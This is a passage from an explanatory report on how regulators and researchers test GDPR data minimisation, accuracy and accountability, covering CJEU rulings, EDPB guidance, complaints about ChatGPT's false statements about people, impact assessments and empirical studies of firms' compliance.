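All the figures in the case came from Amazon's own software. The regulator and the court disagreed about whether the same thresholds were excessive, so precise measurement did not settle that question. The retention period was easier to judge because Amazon had to justify it and could not. But the ruling does not set a general maximum. A company that keeps detailed scanner data for 20 days knows that 31 days was too long for Amazon and that the CNIL thought weekly summaries were enough.

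A dispute over SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, produced a firmer number. When a German court releases an insolvent person from their remaining debts, an official online register publishes the decision and deletes it after six months. SCHUFA copied these entries and kept them for three years, following an industry code of conduct that a data protection authority had approved. In December 2023, the CJEU ruled in case C-26/22 that a private agency may not keep such an entry longer than the public register does. The German legislature had already weighed the public's interest in the information against the person's interest in a fresh start and chosen six months. The code of conduct could not justify a longer period. Earlier that year, SCHUFA had already cut its own retention period to six months.

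An inspector can check this time limit by comparing dates. The Court could set it because a legislature had already decided how long the public insolvency register could keep the same information about the same people, and the Court only had to extend that period to a private copy. The limit therefore doesn't cover information that never appears in the register, such as an unpaid phone bill that a telecoms company reports to SCHUFA. The Court left national judges to decide whether the agency could hold a copy during the first six months.

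### Measuring how much data a system needs

Researchers have tried to test by experiment how much data is necessary for systems that learn from it. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega and colleagues (2020) studied recommender systems, which predict what a person will like from their past ratings. They used two public datasets of ratings, one for films and one for places on Google. For some users, they kept only part of each person's history, selected in different ways, such as at random or by taking the most recent ratings, and compared the system's predictions with those it made from the full histories.

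The average loss in quality was often small, which suggests that such services could manage with much less data, but some users received noticeably worse recommendations. Suppose that a service predicts equally well for all of its 1,000 users, and that deleting older ratings increases the average error by 2 per cent. The error may have grown by 2 per cent for everyone, or by 20 per cent for 100 people with unusual tastes and not at all for the other 900.

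Biega and colleagues separated two definitions. Under the global definition, a system holds the least data per person that lets it perform as well, on average, as it would with all the data. Under the per-user definition, it must perform as well for each person. The choice has legal consequences because data minimisation and the requirement that data be "adequate" both protect individuals. A company that adopts the global definition may leave a minority of users with a service that no longer fulfils its purpose for them. Under the per-user definition, it may have to hold more data on people with unusual tastes, who are often the easiest to identify.

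In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), the legal scholar Michèle Finck and the computer scientist Asia Biega argued that data-driven systems could technically use much less data than they do, and that both principles can be applied to them despite real obstacles. One difficulty is that a company seems to need the full dataset to discover that a smaller one would have been enough. Shanmugam and colleagues (2022) proposed a way around this in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*. Their method estimates, during collection, how much accuracy additional data will bring, and gives a point at which to stop.

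More recently, in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2025), Ganesh and colleagues treated minimisation as an optimisation problem, removing as much data as possible while keeping a model's performance. In their experiments, this did not bring the privacy benefits people would expect. Data about a person tend to be related, so an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a missing value from the ones that remain. An inspector who counts only the deleted fields would miss this risk.

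Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) tested how much personal detail users could remove from their questions to a chatbot without getting worse answers. Users could redact 85.7 per cent of it with GPT-5, but only 19.3 per cent with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. The amount of data necessary for the same task therefore depends on the tool, and can fall as tools improve. This supports the EDPB's advice to review necessity periodically.

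A regulator using any of these methods still has to choose how much loss of quality is acceptable, and whether that limit applies to the average user or to every user. The CJEU's phrase "just as effectively" might suggest that no loss is acceptable, although its test also includes the word "reasonably".

### Necessity in AI training

Text from the web has no fields to check one by one, and a general-purpose model has a broad purpose. The EDPB addressed AI training in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. Under the opinion, when a developer relies on its legitimate interests, regulators should check whether the processing actually serves those interests and whether a less intrusive way exists. If the developer could achieve the same purpose with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is not necessary. Regulators should also consider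 whether the amount of personal data is proportionate, and technical measures that make people harder to identify can count in the developer's favour.

The opinion sets no maximum volume and leaves national authorities to assess each case. A developer can still adapt most of the six steps. It can leave out whole categories of sources, such as health forums, and strip phone numbers and identity numbers from the rest. It can also compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered text, which would give an inspector results to examine. The comparison is much easier for a narrow purpose than for a broad one. A developer building a translation model can measure whether translations get worse without people's names, but if a model is meant to do almost anything, nearly any omitted text might have helped with something.

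The higher regional court in Cologne, Germany, accepted an argument of this kind in May 2025. In urgent proceedings, it refused to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public posts, and found that Meta had no equally effective and less intrusive alternative.

The deletion date is also harder to apply. A developer can delete its training data when training ends, but the model may have memorised some of it. The EDPB therefore treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that data from the model, or obtain it through the model's answers, by means they might reasonably use. A supervisor can test this by trying to extract the data.

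## Deciding whether personal data is accurate enough

How accurate a controller must keep personal data depends on its purpose, as does how much the controller may hold. A misspelt surname does little harm on a newsletter's mailing list, but if a border guard checks the same name against a list of wanted people, the guard may stop the wrong traveller. An inspector therefore has to find out what a record is for before deciding whether it is accurate enough.

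### Wrong answers in an exam

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an accounting exam four times. In 2010 he asked the institute that ran the exam for all the data it held about him. It sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, which it did not regard as personal data. The Irish data protection commissioner agreed and refused to investigate. The dispute eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data.

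The commissioner and the Irish government had objected that candidates would then have a right to correct their scripts. The Court replied that candidates cannot use this right to improve their answers after the exam. The institute collected the answers to find out how much the candidate knew on the day, and the mistakes help show that. A wrong answer is therefore accurate data about the candidate. The data would be inaccurate if the institute had swapped two candidates' scripts, lost some of the pages or recorded comments that did not reflect what the examiner thought.

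An inspector can look for all of these errors without knowing any accounting. The same reasoning applies to opinions in other files. A manager's harsh appraisal is accurate data if it records what the manager thought, even if the employee considers it unfair. The employee may still be able to add a statement, because Article 16 lets people add to data that are incomplete for the purpose of the processing.

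### A gender entry in a register

The purpose is harder to establish when a record has several uses. VP, an Iranian national, obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of being transgender. Medical certificates stated that VP was born female and had a male gender identity, but the asylum authority registered VP as female. In 2022 the authority refused to correct the entry because VP had not proved that they had had surgery.

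*GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on this case (*Deldits*), explains how the judges applied the purpose test. If the authority collected the entry to identify the person, it would appear to refer to the gender the person lives in, not the one assigned at birth. The Hungarian court had to verify this. Hungary could not refuse the correction on the ground that its law has no procedure for recognising transgender identity.

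The Court also ruled that a person who asks for a correction may have to provide "relevant and sufficient evidence" that the data are wrong, as far as the authority can reasonably require it. A medical certificate may be enough, and an authority may never demand proof of surgery. The surgery requirement was also only an administrative practice, while the GDPR allows states to restrict the right to correction only through legislation, according to FRA's *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), a page of extracts from the EU's fundamental rights agency.

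An official's description of the register can still decide the case. Szabó (2026), in *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register*, describes a later claim by a woman whose entry in Hungary's population register says "male". Hungary's supreme court rejected the claim, reasoning that the register copies this entry from the birth registry, which records sex at birth, so the entry was correct for what it recorded. Szabó, who advised the claimant's side, objected that the field is called "sex", not "sex at birth", and that officials use the register to identify people in everyday dealings. Hungary had not published the decisions when he wrote, so this account relies on his partisan summary. By his account, the court inferred the entry's purpose from its source rather than from how officials use it, which fits poorly with *Deldits*.

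### Steps that an inspector can check

Nobody can verify every entry in a large database, so the EDPB guidelines on data protection by design focus on what the controller does to prevent and correct errors. The table groups their main points into four steps and adds records that would show whether the controller took each one.

| Step | What the controller does | Records an inspector could ask for |
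|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources | Chooses sources that are correct and up to date | A list of sources, with reasons for trusting them |
| Verification at set points | Checks data with the person before use and at later stages, depending on how often the data change | Dates and results of the checks |
| Correction | Gives people access to their data and corrects errors without delay | A log of requests and replies |
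| Containing errors | Stops an error from spreading to other systems | A list of systems and recipients that received the correction |

Correction is the easiest step to check because the GDPR sets a deadline. The controller must normally answer a correction request within one month, or up to three months if the request is complex. While the controller checks a disputed entry, the person can ask it to suspend most uses of the data. After correcting the entry, the controller must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The 1995 directive already contained a similar duty.

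Accuracy sometimes requires collecting more data. In one of the EDPB's examples, two patients arrive at a clinic at the same time for the same treatment, and their names are not enough to tell them apart. The clinic needs a unique identifier for each, even though data minimisation would otherwise discourage this. It also keeps time-stamped records of changes, so staff can trace a correction made in one system but not in another.

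The British insurer Prudential shows what happens without such checks. In 2007 it merged the records of two customers who shared a first name, surname and date of birth. Tens of thousands of pounds meant for one customer's retirement fund ended up in the other's account. Prudential received several warnings, including a letter in April 2010 in which one of the customers pointed out that his address had not changed for over 15 years, but it did not correct the accounts until that September. In 2012 the ICO fined it £50,000. The penalty covered only the last six months, when Prudential had the letter but failed to investigate properly. The ICO did not have to decide how careful an insurer should be when merging records, because Prudential had good reason to investigate once it received the letter.

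Between November 2018 and June 2019, Bank of Ireland reported 22 incidents in which its systems sent corrupted data to the Central Credit Register, the national database of loans. One incident affected 47,000 customers. The Irish DPC found that 19 of the incidents were personal data breaches. In 2022 it fined the bank €463,000 for inadequate security and for failures in reporting the breaches to the DPC and to customers, rather than for inaccuracy as such. Wrong loan data can be a security failure as well as an accuracy failure, and an inspector can use the bank's emails to check whether it met the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach to the DPC.

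### Accurate records and accurate predictions

These steps deal with incorrectly recorded facts. Software that predicts something about a person raises a different problem, because nobody knows at the time whether the prediction is right. The ICO's guidance on AI therefore distinguishes two meanings of accuracy. In data protection law, accuracy concerns whether personal data are correct. "Statistical accuracy" is how often a system gives the right answer on test cases with known answers. The ICO does not require a system to be right every time, but it expects controllers to mark predictions as estimates and not store them as facts.

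The EDPB's guidelines list both ideas together. Each item of data should be as accurate as its purpose needs, and systems should produce fewer false positives and negatives. In the guidelines' example, an insurance company trains an AI system to estimate risk. It uses correct data from a representative group of customers, tests the system before release and reviews the results regularly. These steps improve the system on average, but they do not show whether the company's file on an individual customer is right.

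Suppose that a credit agency uses software to work out who has an unpaid court judgment, by matching names and dates of birth with court lists. The agency tests it on 1,000 people whose situation it already knows:

| | Unpaid judgment | No unpaid judgment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the person | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Software does not flag the person | 15 | 925 | 940 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

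The software is right about 950 of the 1,000 people, so it is 95 per cent accurate. But 35 of the 60 people it flags have no unpaid judgment. A program that never flagged anyone would be 96 per cent accurate and would find nobody with an unpaid judgment.

Anna is one of the 35. If the agency writes "unpaid court judgment" in her file, the entry is false, however accurate the software is on average. When she sends proof from the court, the agency must correct the entry and tell the banks that received it. If it replies that its software is 95 per cent accurate and leaves the entry in place, it breaches its duty to her.

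The agency could instead write that its software had found a possible match, and that about 42 per cent of such matches are correct. This would be accurate as a record of an estimate, much as the examiner's comments were in *Nowak*. Anna could still challenge the data behind the estimate, for instance if the software had confused her with a woman of the same name. But the careful wording would give her little protection if a bank rejects every applicant with a possible match, because the bank is then treating the estimate as a fact.

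### False statements by language models

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can write a fluent but false biography of a real person. Often there is no wrong record behind the biography to correct. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, stresses that the model generates such statements itself rather than copying them from incorrect training data.

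Jansen also asks whether an invented statement is personal data at all, which could depend on whether it looks like fact or fiction. If it is not, the accuracy principle doesn't apply and the person has to rely on other law, such as defamation. *Nowak* suggests a broad definition of personal data, covering any information linked to a person by its content, purpose or effect, including opinions. A story that names a man, mentions his home town and accuses him of murder seems to fit easily, at least when the chatbot presents it as true.

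In May 2024 the EDPB published a report by its ChatGPT taskforce, which Europe's national data protection authorities had set up the year before. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT's answers could be wrong. Hummel, in *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*, reports that the taskforce considered such transparency measures helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". The taskforce pointed out that users are likely to believe what the chatbot writes about people, true or not. Varley (2024), in *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, adds that it rejected contract terms that make users responsible for what they type into the chat.

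The report set out a non-binding common position while national investigations were still running. It ruled out relying on warnings alone but did not specify what else a company would have to do.

Two complaints by noyb test the accuracy principle. The earlier one, from April 2024, concerns a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Max Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. OpenAI told him that it could not correct the date. The other complaint, noyb (2025), concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never faced a criminal charge. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It got his home town and the number of his sons right. He complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete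 the output and adjust the model to produce accurate results about him, and suggested a fine.

Neither case moved quickly. noyb filed Schrems's complaint in Austria, and its case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2024), shows that the Austrian authority first attempted a settlement and then decided that it was not solely responsible for the case. The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish DPC in January 2025 and was still pending at the end of that year. Holmen's complaint also went to the DPC, although noyb had argued that OpenAI's Irish office does not control the model. In late November 2026, noyb still listed Holmen's complaint as pending, with no new entry since June 2025. The Italian authority found that OpenAI had breached the accuracy principle, among others, and fined it €15 million (Chiara, 2025), but a court has since annulled that decision.

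### Can a chatbot comply?

The law professor Florence G'sell argues in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* (2025) that AI training datasets are too large for anyone to verify, and that developers can neither prevent false outputs nor systematically correct them afterwards. She concludes that compliance with the accuracy principle "appears unattainable", and offers this as an example of a broad legal principle that technology has made unworkable within a few years.

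Her argument is convincing if the law requires a model never to make a false statement about anyone. But Article 5 requires "every reasonable step", and the EDPB's guidelines tie the effort expected to the risks of using the data. A developer that could not have foreseen the Holmen story can still act once he reports it, just as Prudential could have acted on its customer's letter. Whether it then has reasonable steps to take depends on the available tools, and there is some evidence on each of the main ones.

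One option is a filter that blocks certain outputs. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write certain names. They included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as a convicted criminal, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely linked to a sexual harassment case. OpenAI could stop false statements about a known person, but only by also blocking true ones and statements about other people with the same name. In Schrems's case, G'sell reports, OpenAI argued that blocking all personal data about him would restrict freedom of expression and access to information, because he is a public figure. That objection is much weaker for Holmen, because the public has little need to ask a chatbot about him.

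An inspector can test a filter by asking the same question 200 times in different words, before and after the complaint. If the false story appears twice, someone still has to decide whether that is too often.

A correction route is less promising, at least in the form OpenAI has described. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) covers a complaint by someone who wanted to see what data about them OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI explained that it has no index of people in its training data. It can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this won't find every passage about a person. It searched for the complainant's email address and did not find it. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training and not to train on content from their account. The Commission closed the case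 when the complainant did not reply.

This route might help someone whose real phone number is in the data, but it would not help Holmen, since the invented murders probably appear nowhere in the data. Removing true information about him could even leave the model with more to invent. Looking facts up when a question is asked seems to work better. ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about him, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, and noyb attributes this to the chatbot's internet access. That weakens G'sell's claim that developers cannot prevent such errors. However, a web search can also return false or outdated pages, and nobody has shown that the model would describe him accurately without one.

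If accuracy depends on purpose, a company's remaining option is to state a narrower purpose. It could say that its model writes plausible text and does not supply facts. The taskforce gave this some support when it wrote that the purpose of the processing is to train ChatGPT "and not necessarily to provide factually accurate information". G'sell quotes that passage but not the taskforce's finding that warnings are insufficient. The ICO took a similar line in its 2024 consultation on generative AI. It said that a tool that helps game designers invent storylines does not need to produce true statements, while one that summarises customer complaints does.

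A company's stated purpose only helps its case if it matches how people use the product. The Article 29 Working Party had already told inspectors to look past a misleading notice to the real purpose. A company that sells a story generator can credibly argue that its purpose doesn't require factual accuracy, especially if the tool refuses questions about real people. That argument is much harder to make for a general chatbot that answers "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" by searching the web.

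## Making organisations prove compliance, and measuring whether conduct changed

A company usually knows long before any inspector whether its stated purpose matches what its product does. Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the accountability paragraph, therefore requires the controller to prove compliance, including after a security breach.

Suppose a gym scans its members' faces at the door. If the authority had to prove the scans unnecessary, it would need to study the gym's queues, staffing costs and the alternatives on the market. Under the accountability principle, the gym has to explain why a membership card would not work just as well, and it loses if it can't. Amazon lost on its 31-day storage period in the same way.

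Before 2018, organisations had to notify the authorities of most data processing, and the authorities checked risky kinds in advance. The GDPR replaced this with self-assessment (Rijo, 2026, *DPIA*). Organisations now keep the paperwork themselves, and the authority sees most of it only when it asks.

### The record and the assessment

Controllers prove compliance mainly through two documents. The record of processing, under Article 30, lists a controller's purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients and, where possible, the planned deletion dates and security measures. Under Article 35, a controller must also complete an impact assessment before starting any processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate and what risks it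 poses to people, and set out measures against those risks.

An inspector can quickly check whether these documents exist. If they are missing, the controller has breached the GDPR even if it treats the data well. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) explain that a controller can be fined for skipping a required assessment, carrying it out incorrectly or not consulting the authority when necessary. The maximum fine is €10 million or, for a company, 2 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

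The documents do not determine whether the processing is lawful. In case C-60/22, an asylum seeker in Germany argued that the migration office had processed his file unlawfully, partly because its record of processing was incomplete. The Court of Justice ruled in May 2023 that such a gap does not by itself make the processing unlawful, and so did not give him the right to have his data erased. Conversely, a controller with a complete record and a long assessment can still be collecting far too much data.

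### Nine criteria and a rule of thumb

"High risk" is as vague as "necessary", and a controller that decides its project is not high risk avoids the assessment altogether. The GDPR names three kinds of processing that always need one:

- extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

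For all other processing, the Article 29 Working Party proposed nine criteria and advised that processing that meets two of them usually needs an assessment, though one can be enough. The controller has to count the criteria without considering its planned safeguards, so it cannot avoid the assessment by promising encryption.

The bus company that breathalyses its drivers before each shift shows how the count works:

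| Criterion | The breath tests |
|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | Not for alcohol alone, but yes if managers use the records to judge punctuality |
| Automated decisions with legal or similar effects | Only if a failed test suspends the driver without human review |
| Systematic monitoring | Yes, every driver before every shift |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes |
| Large scale | Depends on the number of drivers and the storage period |
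| Matching or combining datasets | Only if the company compares the tests with other records, such as the rota |
| Vulnerable people | Yes, because employees have little power to refuse |
| Innovative technology | Probably not |
| Preventing people from using a right, service or contract | Arguable, since a driver who fails cannot start work |

The tests clearly meet at least three of the criteria, so the company should expect to need an assessment. Processing that a law requires can be exempt if the law regulates the specific operation and the legislature assessed its impact when passing the law. Even if that exemption covered the alcohol tests, it would not cover the punctuality checks, which serve a different purpose.

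Counting the criteria is quick, but deciding whether each one is met still takes interpretation. The GDPR does not define "large scale", and the guidelines only list factors to consider, such as the number of people and the geographical extent. The guidelines also depart from their own rule of thumb. An individual doctor's patient files meet two criteria, sensitive data and vulnerable people, but the guidelines say they do not need an assessment because a recital of the GDPR says so.

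A controller that meets the criteria may still conclude that the risk is not high, but it must then record its reasons and the views of its data protection officer, the internal adviser whom many organisations must appoint. Whatever it concludes, the inspector has a document to request. This is probably the trigger's most useful feature, because a controller that decides to do nothing has to state and defend that decision.

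National authorities must also publish lists of processing that requires an assessment. When the EDPB reviewed 22 draft lists in September 2018, it asked some authorities to add items and others to remove them, according to Rijo. The Digital Omnibus would replace the national lists with a single EU list, according to the law firm Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*.

### Templates, consultation and certificates

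A controller may write its assessment in any format. To make assessments more consistent, the EDPB drafted a common form, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), and consulted on it until June. In it, the controller lists each item of personal data and justifies needing it, sharing it with each recipient and keeping it for the chosen period. The controller also has to explain why any secondary use is compatible with the original purpose. For each principle in Article 5, it names the supporting measures, discusses whether they work and marks them as planned, partially implemented or implemented.

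The template's table on data quality has a column for "metrics, requirements or thresholds". The credit agency in the earlier example, whose software was right about only 42 per cent of the people it flagged, would have to write down what share it considers acceptable and why. The law sets no figure, but once the agency commits to one, an inspector can test the software against it. This is weakened by the agency choosing its own threshold. Under its earlier guidelines, the EDPB also lets controllers explain why they think their measures are effective instead of using measurable indicators.

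The template is optional for organisations, though Matheson says the Digital Omnibus could eventually make it compulsory. After the consultation, the national authorities will either adopt it as their only standard or align their own templates with it, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). The advertising industry body IAB Europe called the draft too complex for many organisations in its *Response to the public consultation on the EDPB DPIA Template* (2026), while d.pia.lab, a research group in Brussels, welcomed it as a step towards more consistent assessments.

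Prior consultation under Article 36 lets a regulator see an assessment before the project starts. If the risk remains high despite the planned measures, the controller must consult the authority, which has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases. Controllers seldom use the procedure and have little reason to, because they rate the remaining risk themselves and can avoid a delay of up to 14 weeks by rating it "medium".

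Authorities can still challenge the rating later. Rijo reports that FC Barcelona was fined under Article 35 even though it had rated 14 of 17 risks as low. In the UK, the ICO investigated My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to Snapchat in 2023. In October 2023, the ICO provisionally found Snap's risk assessment inadequate, particularly for children. It closed the case in May 2024, after Snap had produced a more thorough assessment and shown that it had safeguards in place. By then, the chatbot had been available for more than a year.

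Certification lets an accredited body confirm that a particular kind of processing meets approved criteria. A certificate lasts for up to three years and does not reduce the controller's responsibility. The EDPB approved the first EU-wide seal, Europrivacy, only in October 2022, more than four years after the GDPR began to apply. Controllers may cite certificates and codes of conduct in their assessments, but the SCHUFA case showed that following an approved code does not make a practice lawful.

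### The AI Act's version

The AI Act copies the impact assessment. From 2 December 2027, Article 27 requires certain deployers (organisations that use high-risk systems) to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they start using them. In November 2026 the European Commission published a draft template for the assessment and invited comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

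The AI Act makes two changes that should help inspectors. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises products already in use. Under the GDPR, the data protection authority receives an assessment only if it asks for one or if the controller consults it. Article 27 of the AI Act also lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment or copy parts of it, which saves work but may carry old mistakes into the new document.

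The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, merges the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments into one 64-page form. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the key elements that a model template should contain.

### When documents replace compliance

The most serious criticism of this approach comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on how American companies responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but gave little detail on how to comply. Companies wrote anti-discrimination policies, set up grievance procedures and hired staff to run them. These measures became the normal signs of a responsible employer, and judges began to treat them as evidence that a company did not discriminate, often without asking whether they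 worked.

Edelman and colleagues tested this in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), an analysis of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to such structures more often over time, and were most likely to do so when the plaintiffs had little clout and the case depended on something the judge could not observe. Both conditions are common in data protection, where an individual complainant faces a large company and neither the complainant nor the authority can easily see inside its databases.

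The law professor Ari Waldman applied the argument to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Companies hand compliance to specialists and to outside vendors, whose software produces records, assessments and audit trails. The vendors decide in practice what the law requires, and a company can complete every form without changing its product. If regulators accept the forms as proof of compliance, the industry's reading of the law becomes the official one.

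The approval of SCHUFA's industry code is one sign of this in Europe. *Compliance and enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) describes the AI Act as "privatising law-making and law enforcement" within a broad public framework, with authorities mainly monitoring the compliance systems that companies set up. The same concern applies to the safety documents that AI developers write about their own models.

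The criticism is less convincing as an argument against asking for documents at all. The judges in Edelman's study wrongly inferred good conduct from the existence of a policy. An authority can avoid this mistake by testing what the document claims. A false statement in an assessment can also help an inspector. If a company marks a deletion routine as "implemented" but still has ten-year-old records on its servers, the inspector has clear evidence against the company.

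Another reply is that vague duties can strengthen the people inside a company who care about privacy. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers and others in the United States and four European countries. In the United States and Germany, they found influential privacy officers who took part in business decisions and product design. They attributed the American result partly to open-ended legal standards, which left companies unsure what the regulator would object to next and so in need of senior people who could anticipate it. In Spain and France, where authorities relied more on detailed requirements such as registration, privacy work was more often a matter of completing formalities.

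According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), the auditing required by the GDPR forced companies to closely examine their existing practices and their vendors' reliability. The paper also describes the privacy policies that companies sent out in May 2018 as inane.

Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, so their account may not fit an ordinary company, and they did the interviews before the GDPR. Influence also doesn't guarantee results, since a privacy officer can attend every product meeting and still lose the argument. If privacy staff get their influence from uncertainty, a template that tells a company exactly what to write may reduce that influence, even as it makes the inspector's work easier.

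### Did firms store less data?

Interviews and court cases cannot show whether companies in general changed their behaviour. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024, revised February 2026), is the largest study of this. They obtained a global cloud provider's monthly records of how much data storage and computing tens of thousands of firms used from 2015 to 2021. They then compared firms operating only in the EU with similar American firms in the same industry, before and after the GDPR took effect.

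Two years after that date, the EU firms stored about 26 per cent less data than the comparison with American firms would predict, and used about 15 per cent less computing. They could have stored less than predicted without deleting any files. For example, if a typical American firm's storage had grown from 100 to 200 terabytes over the period, a comparable EU firm's would have grown to about 149.

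The difference held up in several checks. Demirer and colleagues found similar results when they left out firms that used more than one cloud provider, which might have moved their data from one provider to another. They also found similar results among start-ups, which tend to have no servers of their own. Leaving out firms that used web services barely changed the results, so changes to cookie banners cannot be the whole explanation.

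They also estimated how much more expensive the GDPR had made data:

| | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Cost of data, average firm | 22.4 per cent |
| Cost of data, software firms | 28.1 per cent |
| Cost of data, service firms | 20.3 per cent |
| Cost of data, manufacturers | 15.3 per cent |
| Total variable production costs, by industry | 0.1 to 0.6 per cent |

The last figure is small because data is a small share of firms' spending, but it still comes to €18.1 billion a year across the industries studied. Larger firms faced smaller increases, perhaps because they can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over more data.

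Demirer and colleagues had no invoices for compliance, so they inferred its cost from the firms' behaviour. They calculated how much data each firm would have stored at the prices it paid, and attributed the unexplained reduction to a higher cost. A firm that stored less because it feared a fine would look the same as one that had reviewed its files and found half of them unnecessary. The records also cover all data, so a gigabyte of machine readings counts as much as a gigabyte of medical files. The study therefore cannot show that firms became better at judging what personal data they need. It also leaves out multinationals, which hold some of the largest collections, and does not try to measure the benefits to people.

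### Trackers, notices and banners

Websites are easier to study because researchers can visit them. Many sites load trackers, small pieces of code from other companies that follow visitors across the web. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 leading websites and found that their use of outside technology vendors fell by about 15 per cent in the week after the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018, it had returned to its earlier level. Klaus Miller and colleagues (2025) compared 294 European and non-European publishers until the end of 2019 and found that the GDPR had reduced trackers by about four per publisher, also roughly 15 per cent. The two results are compatible if tracking grew everywhere after 2018 but more slowly in Europe.

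*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of this research, reports that sites aimed at people outside the EU also cut their connections to vendors. It concludes that the structure of the tracking industry is largely unchanged, and that the GDPR may have strengthened the industry's largest companies. Tracker counts are also a poor measure of data minimisation, because a site that drops four small vendors and keeps one large one may send out just as much information about each visitor.

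Audits of privacy notices measure paperwork more than conduct. Martin Degeling and colleagues examined popular websites in the EU's member states around the time the GDPR took effect. Afterwards, 84.5 per cent had a privacy policy, and 62.1 per cent displayed a cookie notice, up 16 percentage points since January 2018. Most sites that already had a policy updated it. This shows that companies reacted to the deadline, but an updated policy can describe the same use of data.

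Impact assessments are harder to audit because controllers do not have to publish them. Outsiders mostly see the ones that authorities have criticised, which are unlikely to be typical. An authority could request a random sample and check the assessments' claims against the systems they describe. Notifications under the AI Act should make this easier.

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent study, covers a narrower duty. Consent is valid only if refusing is as easy as agreeing, so a banner with an "accept" button also needs a "reject" button. The researchers used web archives to reconstruct 11,364 websites from 30 countries at 25 points between 2018 and 2024, and found that compliance rose from 2.94 to 30.66 per cent. One of the researchers works at the CNIL, which has enforced this requirement.

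Countries where authorities had given clearer guidance or taken more enforcement action had higher rates. After the CNIL penalised Google and Meta in December 2021 for not offering a "reject" button next to "accept", Google changed its banner across the EU, and Meta made similar changes outside France. The companies that sell ready-made banners contributed little, and their products differed widely. A "reject" button appeared on 55 per cent of pages using Cookiebot and 13 per cent of those using Cookies Consent, both popular providers. This supports part of Waldman's argument, because buying a compliance product did not necessarily make a website compliant.

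The link with enforcement is a correlation, and authorities that issue more guidance may be in countries where website owners already care more about privacy. The method also found only about 53 per cent of the banners that the researchers identified by hand on 500 sites. When a banner lacked a "reject" button, the software detected this in about two thirds of cases, so actual compliance was probably lower than reported. A button may also do nothing when a visitor clicks it.

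Dimova and colleagues excluded anything that required legal judgment, which made their results comparable across 30 countries. This restriction also explains why there is no similar study of purpose limitation or data minimisation, since software can detect a button on a page but cannot tell from the outside whether a shop needs a customer's date of birth.

### Separating the principles from everything else

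None of these studies isolates the effect of the three principles. On 25 May 2018, companies became subject to larger fines, stricter consent rules, new rights for individuals, breach reporting and the accountability duties. Demirer and colleagues list penalties for breaches, security requirements and record-keeping as possible sources of the cost they measured, but do not separate their effects. Their check on web services makes cookie consent a less likely explanation, but does not show which of the other duties mattered.

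Controlled experiments can separate some causes. *RegTrack* (2026) varies the browser, the user's location, the site's hosting location and the user's consent choice, so researchers can distinguish the effect of refusing consent from that of visiting from Europe. This works for trackers because researchers can change each condition, but they cannot do the same with a company's reasons for deleting old files.

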